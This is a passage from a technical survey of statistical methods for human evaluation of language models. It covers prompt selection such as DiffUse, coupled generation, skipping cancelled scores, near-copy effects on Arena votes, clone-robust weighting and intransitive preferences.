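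Part of the large reduction in judgements on NarrativeQA probably comes from how the stopping rule treats ties. The rule requires the leader to win clearly more than half of all judged prompts, and a tie is not a win. If model A wins 40% of prompts, B wins 10% and the rest are ties, a random sample will rarely satisfy the rule, even though A is obviously better. When answers are short, the two models often give identical ones, which have a difference vector of zero. DiffUse puts all the prompts with identical answers in one cluster, and a person judges only one of them. An evaluator could get some of the same benefit by automatically recording identical answers as ties and sampling at random from the rest.

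Subtracting the embeddings matters more than the details of the clustering. Clustering embeddings of the prompts instead did not consistently beat random selection. Changing the clustering algorithm or the way of choosing a prompt from each cluster made little difference. Taking the prompts with the longest difference vectors worked less well, probably because it picks too many unusual cases of the same kind.

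### A bias toward the winner

Short difference vectors lie close together near zero, so the clustering often puts more than half of all prompts into a single cluster. Prompts on which the two models' answers differ a lot fall into small clusters. Each cluster gets one judgement regardless of its size, so DiffUse over-represents these prompts. In the experiments, they were the prompts on which the overall winner was most likely to win, so DiffUse exaggerated the winner's lead, especially with few judgements.

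Suppose that on 600 of 800 prompts the answers are similar and A wins 52% of the time. On the other 200 they are very different and A wins 70%. A's true win rate is

$$\frac{600\times 0.52 + 200\times 0.70}{800} = 56.5\%.$$

If clustering puts 80% of the judgements in the second group, A's expected win rate among the judged prompts is 66.4%. The margin rises from 0.065 to 0.164, so the number of votes needed to identify A as the winner falls from about 620 to about 100. But the evaluator would overstate A's lead by about ten percentage points. Someone deciding whether a small improvement justifies a more expensive model needs to know the actual lead, and can't get it from DiffUse.

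The same emphasis produces the wrong winner if the pattern is reversed. Suppose A wins 60% of the 600 similar pairs, and B wins 65% of the 200 very different ones. A is better overall, with a win rate of about 54%, but it would win only 40% of the judged prompts. More judgements with the same mix would make the wrong verdict look more certain. The error shrinks only as there are enough clusters to cover the similar answers in proportion. This could happen with a model that is usually slightly better but occasionally fails badly, so DiffUse relies on large differences favouring the model that is better overall.

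### When no choice of prompts helps

Lee asks how much an evaluator can gain by moving votes between types of prompt, such as coding and creative writing. Suppose type $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of all prompts and has preference margin $\delta_i$. One vote on that type carries an amount of information roughly proportional to $\delta_i^2$, so $N_i$ votes carry about $N_i\delta_i^2$. Write $\mu=\sum_i w_i\delta_i^2$ for the average signal over all prompts. Then

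$$\sum_i N_i\delta_i^2 = \sum_i \frac{N_i}{w_i}\,w_i\delta_i^2 \;\ge\; \mu\,\min_i \frac{N_i}{w_i}.$$

If an evaluator divides $B$ votes among the types in proportion to their shares, $N_i/w_i$ equals $B$ for every type, and the votes carry $B\mu$ whichever types contain the signal. Any other division leaves some type with a ratio below $B$, and if all the signal lies in that type, the votes carry less than $B\mu$. For example, with four equally common types and 400 votes, an evaluator could collect 160 votes on one type and 80 on each of the others. If all the signal lies in one of the types with 80 votes, this gives a fifth less information than 100 votes on each type.

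Lee's first allocation theorem turns this into a limit on error rates by showing that, up to constant factors, no way of dividing the votes has a better worst case than proportional sampling. The worst case in the proof puts all the signal on the type that the evaluator has sampled least, although Lee presents the theorem as a result about *diffuse* signal, meaning signal spread evenly over the types. When the signal is even, every division of the votes carries the same information, so no division does better than proportional sampling in that case either. The theorem is best read as advice for an evaluator who doesn't know where the models differ.

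A second theorem covers *two-stage screening*, in which the evaluator first collects a few votes on every type to estimate its margin, then puts all the remaining votes on the types with the largest margins. This has a better error rate than proportional sampling when a few types hold much of the signal. Suppose there are 20 equally common types, four with a margin of 0.20 and sixteen with a margin of 0.02. A vote on one of the four carries nearly five times as much information as an average vote. Under Lee's guidelines, screening takes about 30 votes per type, or 600 in total, which the final test doesn't use. Even if screening finds the right four types, it does better than proportional sampling only when the whole budget exceeds about 760 votes. It won't always find them, because a margin estimated from 30 votes has a standard error of about 0.09.

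Lee replayed stored human votes to see which case applies in practice. On Arena, two-stage screening didn't raise the chance of detecting a difference on average, and sometimes lowered it. On MT-Bench, a fixed set of prompts with structured tasks, screening raised the average chance of detection across 15 pairs of models from 6.7% to 8.1%. Most pairs didn't benefit, and both figures are barely above the 5% chance that the test would report a difference between two equal models.

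### How large real margins are

Whether an evaluator needs these methods depends on how close the models are. Lee found 34 pairs of Arena models with at least 200 votes that picked a winner. Six of them (17.6%) had margins of at most 0.10, with a median of 0.072, which takes about 500 votes to detect. The median over all 34 pairs was 0.321, which takes only 26. Most of the pairs were therefore easy to tell apart, but a few needed more votes than evaluators usually collect. Close pairs also made up 14% of comparisons in a dataset of generated images and 41% of the model pairs on a platform for judging code, although some of those margins rest on as few as ten votes.

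Lee argues that MT-Bench's curated prompts produce larger margins than Arena's open-ended ones, but the reported margins don't show this:

| | Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of models | 34 | 15 |
| Pairs with a margin of at most 0.10 | 17.6% | 20.0% |
| Median margin among those close pairs | 0.072 | 0.037 |
| Median margin among all pairs | 0.321 | 0.285 |

Both medians are smaller for MT-Bench and its share of close pairs is slightly larger, but the samples are too small to be conclusive. A separate comparison with equal numbers of votes favours MT-Bench. With 50 votes, the median lead was 6.6 standard errors on MT-Bench and 3.9 on Arena.

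Lee attributes this to results varying about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Arena as on MT-Bench. That figure is also doubtful, because almost every Arena prompt has only one vote for a given pair of models, which makes its win rate either 0 or 100%. The calculation counts ordinary disagreement among raters as a difference between prompts. MT-Bench has several votes per prompt, so Lee can separate rater disagreement from prompt differences there. Curated prompts may well make differences between models easier to see, but this comparison is weak evidence that they do.

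### Whether the two results conflict

DiffUse reduces the number of human judgements by choosing prompts, while Lee proves that no allocation improves on proportional sampling. They can both be right because they make different assumptions about what the evaluator knows. In Lee's setting, an evaluator can learn where the models differ only by collecting votes. DiffUse starts by comparing the models' answers, which takes no human time. If prompts with very different answers also tend to have large margins, the signal is concentrated in those prompts, and the evaluator can use the difference vectors to find them without a screening stage.

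Lee's worst case, in which the models' real differences lie among answers that look alike, still applies to DiffUse, which collects the fewest judgements on those answers. But Lee's replay on Arena is not evidence against DiffUse, because the replay grouped prompts by coarse features such as language, which reveal little about how much two particular answers differ.

The methods also differ in their aims. DiffUse is meant to identify the model that wins more of the test set, but it has no guarantee on its error rate. Lee's theorems are about detecting whether people have any preference at all. Because the margins are squared, a lead for A on coding and an equal lead for B on writing both count as strong signal, even though neither model is better overall. Two-stage screening has the same limitation as DiffUse, since a win on the selected types of prompt may not carry over to the rest.

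### Prompt selection checked against human scores

Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, tested prompt selection against human judgements. They used existing scores for machine translations in nine language pairs and for summaries of 100 texts. In both cases people had rated single outputs, not voted between two. The researchers chose part of each dataset by various rules and measured how closely it reproduced the full data's verdict on each pair of models, including how certain that verdict was. They then calculated how much data each rule needed to match a random sample:

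| Prompts selected | Translation | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| An automatic score ranks the models as it does on the whole dataset | 71% | 71% |
| The models' outputs are least alike | 77% | 89% |
| The models' automatic scores vary most | 81% | 83% |
| The average automatic score is lowest | 85% | 74% |
| Difficult and discriminating, by a statistical model from educational testing | 87% | 99.5% |

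The best rule saved about 29% of the human work, far below 75%. Zouhar and colleagues also adapted DiffUse to rank many models at once and applied it to the translations. The adapted version's average agreement with the full data was 92.4%, compared with 91.6% for random selection and 93.0% for simply choosing the prompts with the least similar outputs.

The human scores also confirm that selection distorts the size of differences between models. Random samples missed the models' true average scores by 0.008 on average, and selected samples by 0.028 to 0.055, even though the selected samples ranked the models better. Weighting each judgement by the size of its cluster, the obvious correction, lowered agreement with the full ranking from 91.8% to 89.3% for clusters of outputs.

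Using fewer prompts doesn't always reduce the work proportionally. Translations that were difficult for the models also tended to take people longer to judge, and times ranged from under ten seconds to over three minutes, so choosing the hardest prompts can cancel out the time saved. Zouhar and colleagues advise against choosing prompts this way and suggest setting the budget in estimated time instead of number of prompts.

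A more serious weakness of rules based on automatic scores is that they don't favor prompts where a model fails in a way the score doesn't detect, so people may never see those failures. The quality of the score also matters, since selection based on older scores that only count matching strings did no better than random selection.

Later work extends prompt selection to many candidate models. In *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2026) keep a running probability that each model is the best, and next pick the prompt on which the most likely candidates' answers differ most. Across 23 datasets, this took up to 81.8% fewer annotations than the strongest alternative. Each annotation is a reference answer, which lets a program score every model at once. A human vote compares only two answers, so the saving would not carry over directly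 to votes. *Which LLM to pick?* (2026) studies the same selection task for prompts that arrive one at a time.

### Giving both models the same luck

Some of the noise in a comparison comes from the models themselves. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each at random according to the probabilities it computes. Two identical models can therefore give different answers to the same prompt, and one may win by luck.

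Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, remove much of this luck by using the same random numbers for both models. If the models assign the same probabilities at some point in the same text, they then choose the same token. Each model still produces every answer as often as before, and only the pairing of answers changes. For scores $R_A$ and $R_B$,

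$$\operatorname{Var}(R_A-R_B)_{\text{independent}} = \operatorname{Var}(R_A-R_B)_{\text{coupled}} + 2\operatorname{Cov}(R_A,R_B)_{\text{coupled}}.$$

When coupled models tend to succeed and fail together, their scores have positive covariance, which makes the measured difference between them less noisy. On questions with known answers, coupling two Llama models of different sizes reduced the number of samples needed for the same precision by 40%. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models and disappeared for very different ones. The method requires access to token probabilities and a shared vocabulary, so it suits a developer comparing versions of one model.

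With pairwise votes, coupling also changes the win rates. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one clearly better. Model A gives the better answer 50% of the time and model B 40%.

| Out of 1,000 comparisons | A wins | B wins | Identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent generation | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Coupled generation | 100 | 0 | 900 |

Model A leads by 100 wins with either method, but raters have to judge only 100 pairs with coupling, compared with 500 with independent generation. Discarding ties can mislead, because A's share of the remaining votes is then 60% with independent generation and 100% with coupling, even though the same two models are being compared.

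With three or more models, coupling can even change the ranking. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with two prompts and three models. Model A gives the better answer to the first prompt 40% of the time and to the second 100% of the time. The rates are 48% and 90% for model B, and 50% and 89% for model C. Ranked by average win rate, C comes first and A last with independent generation, but A comes first with coupling. This reversal depends on giving no credit for ties. If each tie counts as half a win, both methods rank A first, C second and B third.

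The researchers also compared six Llama variants on 500 Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. They couldn't separate an 8-billion-parameter model from a compressed copy of it using independent generation, but the original ranked higher when they used coupling. They didn't test whether human raters would give the same result.

### Skipping scores that cancel

*Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses matching answers to reduce how many answers people must score. If a model gives the same answer before and after an update, that answer's score cancels out of the difference between the two versions, so nobody needs to score it. The paper's method, Contrast-Aware Feedback Acquisition (CAFA), adds up how often each distinct answer counts for and against each model, and requests a score only if the total isn't zero.

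Independently written answers rarely match, so CAFA works best with a coupling method that applies to whole answers. The original model first writes an answer. If the updated model is at least as likely to write it, the evaluator uses the same answer for both. If the updated model is only three quarters as likely to write it, the evaluator reuses it 75% of the time. When the answer isn't reused, the updated model supplies a different one, drawn from those the update made more likely. This preserves each model's distribution of answers.

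For a fixed set of answers and a fixed scorer, Zhang and colleagues prove that CAFA gives exactly the same average difference as scoring every answer. They also prove that no method can skip any of the scores CAFA uses and stay exact for every possible scorer. Estimating the uncertainty of the difference can require some scores that cancel from the average. Reporting the original model's average alongside all the differences requires a score for every distinct answer.

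Once duplicates were removed, CAFA avoided 56% of the remaining scoring after a small update to one model and 90% after a small update to another. The saving shrinks as training moves a model away from its starting point. In one set of training runs, it fell from 60–80% after 10 steps to 15–23% after 50 and 6–7% after 250. Coupling and CAFA together cut the combined cost of generating and scoring by 46–51% at similar precision. Most of that reduction came from coupling, which needed 8 answers per prompt instead of 16 to reach the target.

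The guarantee covers only the arithmetic, so the scores themselves may still be wrong. AI judges gave all the scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, and Zhang and colleagues state that exact recovery doesn't show agreement with human preferences. If a judge overrates long answers, CAFA reproduces that error exactly.

The guarantee also doesn't hold for pairwise votes. Suppose raters always prefer answer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, and two models each give the three answers equally often. If the coupling pairs X from the first model with Y from the second, Y with Z, and Z with X, the first model wins every vote. Reversing the pairs makes it lose every vote, though neither model has changed. An evaluator who collects human votes can still record identical answers as ties without asking raters, but the result then depends on how the remaining answers were paired.

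## How near-copies change votes and scores

The most obvious items to cluster are *near-copies*, which differ from each other in only a few details, such as two versions of one model. Ranking one and giving the others the same score can be risky, because votes between near-copies fit the Bradley–Terry model less well than votes between unrelated items, and adding a single near-copy to a list can change which item comes first.

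### Votes between related models

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, studied 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Before using any votes, they sorted the pairs into four kinds. Some were versions of one model, such as the March and June 2023 releases of GPT-4. Others were sizes of one generation, such as Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The rest were either other models from one lab or unrelated models. They then added a multiplier to the Bradley–Terry model:

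$$\log\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = k_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j).$$

The multiplier $k_{ij}$ is the pair's *decisiveness*. Bakshi and colleagues set it to 1 for pairs of unrelated models. For every other kind of pair, they estimated a single value together with the scores. A value above 1 means votes are more lopsided than the scores imply. With $k = 1.37$, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and one of 70% becomes 76%.

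| Relation | Pairs | Decisiveness, 2023–24 votes | 95% interval | Decisiveness, 2025 votes | Ties, 2023–24 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.24 | 44% |
| Sizes of one generation | 49 | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.15 | 43% |
| Other models from one lab | 119 | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.17 | not given |
| Unrelated | 2,465 | 1 | | 1 | 35% |

The estimates of decisiveness leave out ties, which are more common between versions and sizes of one model than between unrelated models. Raters often can't choose between near-copies, but when they do choose, they agree on the winner more often than the scores predict.

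Bakshi and colleagues checked several other explanations. Arena collects many votes on a new model just after launch, often against its predecessor, which could distort the comparison. But leaving out each model's first four weeks raised the figure for versions to 1.64, and unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a decisiveness of 0.99. The multipliers also stayed above 1 for English prompts, for coding prompts, and when each model had a separate score for each of 20 topics. Counting a tie as half a win for each side, as Arena does, mattered more, lowering the multipliers to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06.

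The 2025 data are weaker evidence, with only 135,634 votes on 53 newer models. Together, the three multipliers differ significantly from 1, but the individual estimates are imprecise. With the 50-vote minimum per pair used for the older data, the decisiveness multiplier between versions is 1.23, with an interval from 0.97 to 2.37, and the pattern of closer relatives having more decisive votes disappears. Near-copies probably get more decisive votes, but the figure of 1.37 is based on only 17 pairs from 12 model families.

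### Why small differences can be easier to judge

The economist Gérard Debreu described the same pattern in 1960 with two recordings of one piece of music. People split by taste when choosing between a recording and something quite different, but the better of two recordings of the same piece wins more consistently because the two differ only in a few details.

Bakshi and colleagues express this with correlated errors. Suppose a rater's impression of item $i$ is its score plus a random error with variance $\sigma^2$. If the errors for two items have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the difference between the two impressions is

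$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

A rater who dislikes bullet points will mark down both versions of a model that overuses them, and the two errors cancel. The remaining noise is smaller, so the same gap in quality produces more lopsided votes. If $\rho_0$ is the correlation for unrelated items, then

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho_0}{1-\rho}}.$$

If unrelated models are uncorrelated, the multipliers of 1.37, 1.26 and 1.12 correspond to correlations of about 0.47, 0.37 and 0.20. The formula is exact for normally distributed errors and approximate for Bradley–Terry.

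In another dataset, PRISM, 1,396 people rated two to four answers shown together, and their ratings fit this explanation. After adjustment for each model's usual ratings, the correlation between the ratings of two answers was 0.50 for versions of one model and 0.14 for unrelated models, though the dataset had only two pairs of versions. Arena's votes can't show whether errors cancel within a single vote or whether raters differ in their taste for features that related models share.

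Clusters made with ordinary embeddings won't necessarily be the groups with the most decisive votes, because these embeddings mainly capture meaning, and similarity of meaning was the weakest predictor of decisiveness in both the 2024 and 2025 data. In the 2025 data, a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity of wording raised decisiveness by 12%, while the same increase in similarity of meaning raised it by 7%. In the 2024 data, similarity of formatting was the best predictor.

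It's also unclear whether the effect extends from whole models to single responses. Bakshi and colleagues looked for it in 177,467 human comparisons of summaries. Votes between two summaries by the same model had a decisiveness of 1.17 overall, but 1.02 in the larger part of the data. Votes were also less decisive when the two summaries were closer in meaning, which is the opposite of the Arena pattern. The researchers consider this test inconclusive.

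### Estimating a gap without direct votes

If votes between related models are more one-sided, an evaluator who estimates the gap between two versions from their votes against shared opponents will underestimate it. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the 7,797 direct votes that picked a winner, but their results against shared opponents imply a win rate of only 60.3%.

More votes against other opponents don't correct this. Bakshi and colleagues simulated a developer estimating how often a new model beats its older relative. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

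| Votes that pick a winner | Against unrelated opponents, plain Bradley–Terry | Against unrelated opponents, with the multiplier | Directly between the two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| 300 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 3,000 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

With plain Bradley–Terry, about 2.5 points of the error remain however many votes the developer collects. Adding the multiplier removes this bias, but the simulation assumes the developer knows the multiplier's exact value. When Bakshi and colleagues applied multipliers from older votes to newer models, the corrections tended to be too large. The simulated votes also come from the fitted model, so the table shows how much the effect matters if the estimates are right, but it doesn't provide further evidence that the effect exists.

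Comparing two versions directly can also take fewer votes than Bradley–Terry predicts. If the scores imply a 55% win rate, a decisiveness of 1.37 raises it to 56.8%. By the binomial rule, detecting the preference then takes about 560 decisive votes instead of about 1,050. Including ties at the rates in the Arena data, it takes about 1,010 votes instead of about 1,620.

Clustering can cause the opposite error. Suppose most members of a cluster are compared only with each other, and one representative is compared with other clusters. A member beats its representative 57% of the time but would beat an unrelated item as good as the representative only 55% of the time. Bradley–Terry predicts 57% in both cases. Within-cluster votes therefore exaggerate how much members differ when compared with outsiders, unless several members of each cluster are compared with outsiders directly.

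This effect doesn't change Arena's leaderboard much. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for decisiveness, no model moved more than three places and no two versions or sizes of a model swapped order. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, so those votes largely determined the scores. The multiplier also widens a gap without reversing it. An evaluator who only wants the order of Arena's models can ignore the effect, but a design that puts most of its votes inside clusters has too few votes between unrelated models to limit it in the same way. A developer deciding whether a new version is worth a higher price needs the size of the gap, which the indirect estimate gets wrong.

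### How a duplicate changes the ranking

Near-copies can also affect a ranking when the votes are perfectly accurate, because Bradley–Terry scores are linked to average win rates. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that if an evaluator compares all pairs equally often and penalizes large scores, the fitted scores rank items by average win rate, even when the votes don't follow the Bradley–Terry model.

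Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, give an equation that makes this easy to see. Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of votes that item $i$ wins against item $j$, with $p_{ii} = \tfrac12$, and let $\lambda$ set the strength of the penalty. For $n$ items, the fitted scores satisfy

$$\frac1n\sum_j p_{ij} = \lambda \hat s_i + \frac1n\sum_j \sigma(\hat s_i - \hat s_j).$$

The left side is the item's average win rate, counting half a win against itself. The right side increases with the item's score, so one item has a higher score than another exactly when its average win rate is higher. In a sparse design, items face different opponents, so ranking by score and ranking by average win rate can give different orders.

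If a single score per item predicted every win rate exactly, adding duplicates would never change the order, because a better item would do better against any set of opponents. When the votes don't fit that pattern, the order depends on which opponents are in the list. Suppose B beats A 60% of the time, A beats C 90% of the time, and B beats C 65% of the time. An evaluator then adds an exact copy of B, which beats the original 50% of the time.

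| Items in the list | Average win rate of A | Average win rate of B | Average win rate of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.650 | 0.625 | 0.225 |
| A, B, C and a copy of B | 0.567 | 0.583 | 0.267 |

A leads at first because it beats C by a wide margin. Adding a copy of B means A is compared with B twice, so its win over C counts for less and B takes the lead, even though the judgements about A, B and C haven't changed. A copy of C would instead have widened A's lead, to 0.733 against 0.633. The judgements contain no cycle, since B beats both A and C head to head. With equal numbers of votes on all pairs and no penalty, the Bradley–Terry fit predicts that A beats B 52% of the time before the copy is added and 49% afterwards, while the actual figure is 40% in both cases.

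The size of this effect depends on how badly one score per item fits the votes, and in the example the fit is poor. Multiplying the odds along the chain gives B a 93% chance of beating C, but B wins only 65% of the time. On average, single scores fit Arena's votes between unrelated models much better. When Bakshi and colleagues compared the direct log-odds for those pairs with the log-odds implied by shared opponents, the slope was 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. Duplicates would therefore probably shift Arena's order only slightly in this way, though a good average fit can hide larger errors for particular pairs.

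Repeated prompts can change a ranking too. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had a language model judge 17 models on 500 prompts. They then added copies of prompts that the top model did badly on. After 250 copies, that model had fallen well down the ordinary ranking, while a rating method based on game theory kept it first. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) describes a version of Bradley–Terry that gives repeated or very similar comparisons diminishing influence. But ignoring repeated prompts isn't always right, because when many people ask the same question, the repetition shows what they use the models for.

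### Weighting items by how different they are

Procaccia and colleagues give near-copies less influence by weighting each item. They assign every point in the space of possible embeddings to the nearest item in the list, and the item's weight $w_i$ is its share of that space. An isolated item gets a large weight, while near-copies divide a region between them. The weighted fit multiplies each pair's contribution by the weights of both items, and it ranks items by a weighted average win rate,

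$$\sum_j w_j\,p_{ij}.$$

Suppose A, B and C each start with a weight of one third. Adding the copy of B splits B's weight, leaving B and the copy with one sixth each. If each output gets half a win against itself, A's weighted average is 0.600 and B's is 0.583 before and after the split, so A stays first.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that for any tolerance, adding an item close enough to an existing one changes no score by more than that tolerance. To halve the tolerance, their proof requires the new item to be four times as close. The proof assumes that every pair has enough votes for accurate win rates and that each rater's opinion changes smoothly as the embedding changes.

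The smoothness assumption is the weak point, because a wrong digit or a missing "not" barely changes an embedding. The method still handles such errors better than giving every member of a cluster the same score, because each item's score comes from its own votes. Its weight determines how much it counts as an opponent. If raters notice the wrong digit, the faulty answer gets a low score.

The guarantee also covers only the stability of the ranking, not which item deserves to win. Weighting preserves the order by average win rate from before the copy was added, so A stays first even though most raters prefer B to A.

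In the paper's case study, GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance, and it also played three types of rater with different tastes. A second dataset added descriptions that focused on restaurants, which are near-copies of the ones about food. Each dataset had 1,000 preferences. With ordinary Bradley–Terry training, adding the restaurant descriptions moved art ahead of romance to the highest average score. With weighting, the scores hardly changed and romance stayed first. Procaccia and colleagues designed the raters' tastes to show the problem, and they warn that ordinary answers may not fall into such distinct groups. The study shows that weighting can work on real text, but it doesn't measure how often human rankings need it.

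Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, criticise how these weights treat the near-copies themselves. In one of Procaccia and colleagues' examples, three items sit at corners of a square, and one of them has a weight of 0.375. Adding a near-copy beside it reduces its weight to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395. If the two were identical, they would have equal weights, so a tiny difference between items can change their weights sharply.

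The uneven split has little effect if both items have the same win rates, because their combined weight stays about the same. But if the items look alike and raters judge them differently, nearly all the weight may go to the unusual one. Berriaud and Wattenhofer construct alternative weights that are similar for similar items, and adding a copy changes only the weights of items near it. They developed these weights for combining test scores, not human votes, and they let the evaluator choose the distance measure.

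### Removing duplicates instead

An evaluator can merge exact duplicates and pool their votes, and Procaccia and colleagues confirm that this prevents the copies from changing the scores. Merging near-copies requires a similarity cut-off. An item just inside the cut-off is merged, while one just outside it counts in full, and in the example with A, B and C that difference would be enough to change the winner. No cut-off can therefore provide the gradual guarantee that weighting does.

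Removing near-copies saves votes, as clustering does, but the guarantee for weighting requires votes on every pair. For text, where a response often appears in only one comparison, Procaccia and colleagues suggest a compromise of clustering the responses first, so that each cluster collects more votes, and then weighting the clusters.

Comparing only cluster representatives has the same effect on the ranking as removing duplicates. A clustered ranking may therefore disagree with one built from all pairs, even if every cluster is perfect. A ranks first when B and its copy share a cluster, but when all four items are compared, the duplicate moves B into first place.

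### Extra copies as extra chances

Copies can help a developer even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, because each copy gets its own random set of votes. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares this to buying extra lottery tickets. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies of its model instead, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or about 36%.

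Hays and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by simulating new votes, treating Arena's published scores from January 2026 as the truth. Some models gained seven or more places from a single extra copy. The gains were larger in categories with few votes per pair and for models whose scores were close to many others. They would disappear with unlimited votes, unlike the change of winner in the example with A, B and C. Weighting doesn't address this problem, because its guarantee assumes that the win rates are already accurate.

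Hays and colleagues propose that developers rank their own models in advance. Arena would then cap each model's score at the lowest score among the models its developer ranked above it. A developer with two copies would have to name the better one before seeing the votes, so it couldn't benefit from whichever copy got lucky. The rule doesn't require Arena to detect copies, which a developer could disguise with small changes. Its main risk is that developers misjudge their own models, so one variant of the rule ignores a developer's order when the votes clearly separate two models. An evaluator who can identify exact copies can remove the extra chances at a lucky score more simply by pooling the copies' votes into one score.

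## Intransitive judgements and the rankings built on them

A *cycle*, in which raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, is the clearest case where one score per item cannot fit the votes. Any ranking of the three contradicts at least one of those preferences. A cycle can appear in one rater's judgements, or in a group's majority votes even when each member is consistent.

Votes can also depart from the Bradley–Terry model without forming a cycle. Suppose most raters prefer B to A and most prefer A to C. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) distinguishes *weak stochastic transitivity*, which requires only that most raters also prefer B to C, from *strong stochastic transitivity*, which requires that majority to be at least as large as the larger of the other two. The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies the strong form. In the earlier example of a duplicated item, B beat A 60% of the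 time and A beat C 90%, but B beat C only 65%, so the votes met the weak condition but not the strong one. In people's rankings of sushi in *Carrot and Stick* (2024), no three kinds formed a majority cycle, but only 69% of triples met the strong condition.

### Where cycles come from

Chance alone produces many cycles when votes are few. Three pairs with one vote each have eight possible results, two of which are cycles, so three equally good items form a cycle a quarter of the time. If A beats B and B beats C 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model implies that A beats C 69% of the time. One vote per pair still produces a cycle 22% of the time in this case. With 25 votes per pair, the majority results form a cycle only about 4% of the time.

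A single rater with a clear order in mind can also slip. *A Bayesian Mallows approach to non-transitive pair comparison data* (2017) gives each rater a fixed order and a probability $\theta$ of reversing any verdict. Three items then form a cycle if the rater reverses only the verdict on the best and the worst, or reverses both of the other verdicts and not that one. The total probability is

$$\theta(1-\theta)^2 + \theta^2(1-\theta) = \theta(1-\theta),$$

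so a rater who slips 10% of the time produces a cycle in 9% of triples.

Even careful raters can produce cycles, because they may weigh several attributes and change which one decides. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people choices among five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of winning \$5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning \$4.00. Neighbouring gambles had nearly the same chance of winning, so some people chose the larger prize. The same people chose the likelier win when offered the two extremes, because the difference in chances was too large to ignore. Tversky had picked participants who leaned this way in a trial session, so the experiment shows that individuals can cycle repeatedly but not how common this is. A rater of AI answers could do the same by choosing the better-written answer when two are about equally accurate and the more accurate one when the gap in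 accuracy is obvious.

Even a fixed rule can lead to a cycle. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) looked for cycles in individual choices between specially designed lotteries. Suppose lottery X pays £15, £15 or £3, Y always pays £10, and Z pays £27, £5 or £5, with each listed payoff equally likely. X pays more than Y two times in three, Y pays more than Z two times in three, and Z pays more than X five times in nine. Anyone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

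A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when no individual member's preferences do. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785, and it can occur with only three raters. If the first ranks three responses A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B, then a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

| Pair | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Majority |
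|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A, by 2 to 1 |
| B or C | B | B | C | B, by 2 to 1 |
| C or A | A | C | C | C, by 2 to 1 |

More raters with the same three opinions would only make these majorities more certain. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that when no pair is tied, a list of scores can agree with every majority if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. They also chose at random the shares of raters holding each of the six possible orders of three responses, and about 6% of the draws gave a cycle.

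They also prove that if a fixed number of raters each draw a ranking at random from one common model, cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. This is a limited problem for ranking. Under that model, the chance that a rater places one response above another follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so if the responses differ in strength, the majority preferences of a large enough group contain no cycle. The cycles in the theorem come from having few raters for many responses, and the theorem guarantees only one cycle, which may involve three responses among hundreds.

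Finally, raters may look more closely at some pairs than at others. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log-odds of a vote for $i$ over $j$ as

$$\ell_{ij} = \eta_{ij} + \beta_{ij}(R_i - R_j).$$

Here $R_i$ is the value a rater would give item $i$ after full consideration, $\beta_{ij}$ is the non-negative attention raters give the pair, and $\eta_{ij}$ covers habits such as favouring a familiar format. If $\eta$ is zero and $\beta$ is the same for every pair, the Bradley–Terry model holds. If $\beta$ varies, usually no set of scores fits the log-odds. But uneven attention can't reverse a majority by itself, so a majority cycle requires a nonzero $\eta$.

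People differ in how strongly their votes respond to a given gap. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The increase in log-odds for each step in the true gap varied sixfold between people, from 0.45 to 2.70. If different people judge different pairs, $\beta$ therefore varies across pairs too.

### Counting triads and adding up log-odds

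The oldest measure of intransitivity counts *circular triads*, which are cycles of three items. Suppose an evaluator has one verdict, such as the majority's, for every pair of $n$ items. A triple without a cycle has exactly one item that beats both of the others. An item with $w_i$ wins plays that part in $w_i(w_i-1)/2$ triples, so subtracting these from the total number of triples leaves the circular ones:

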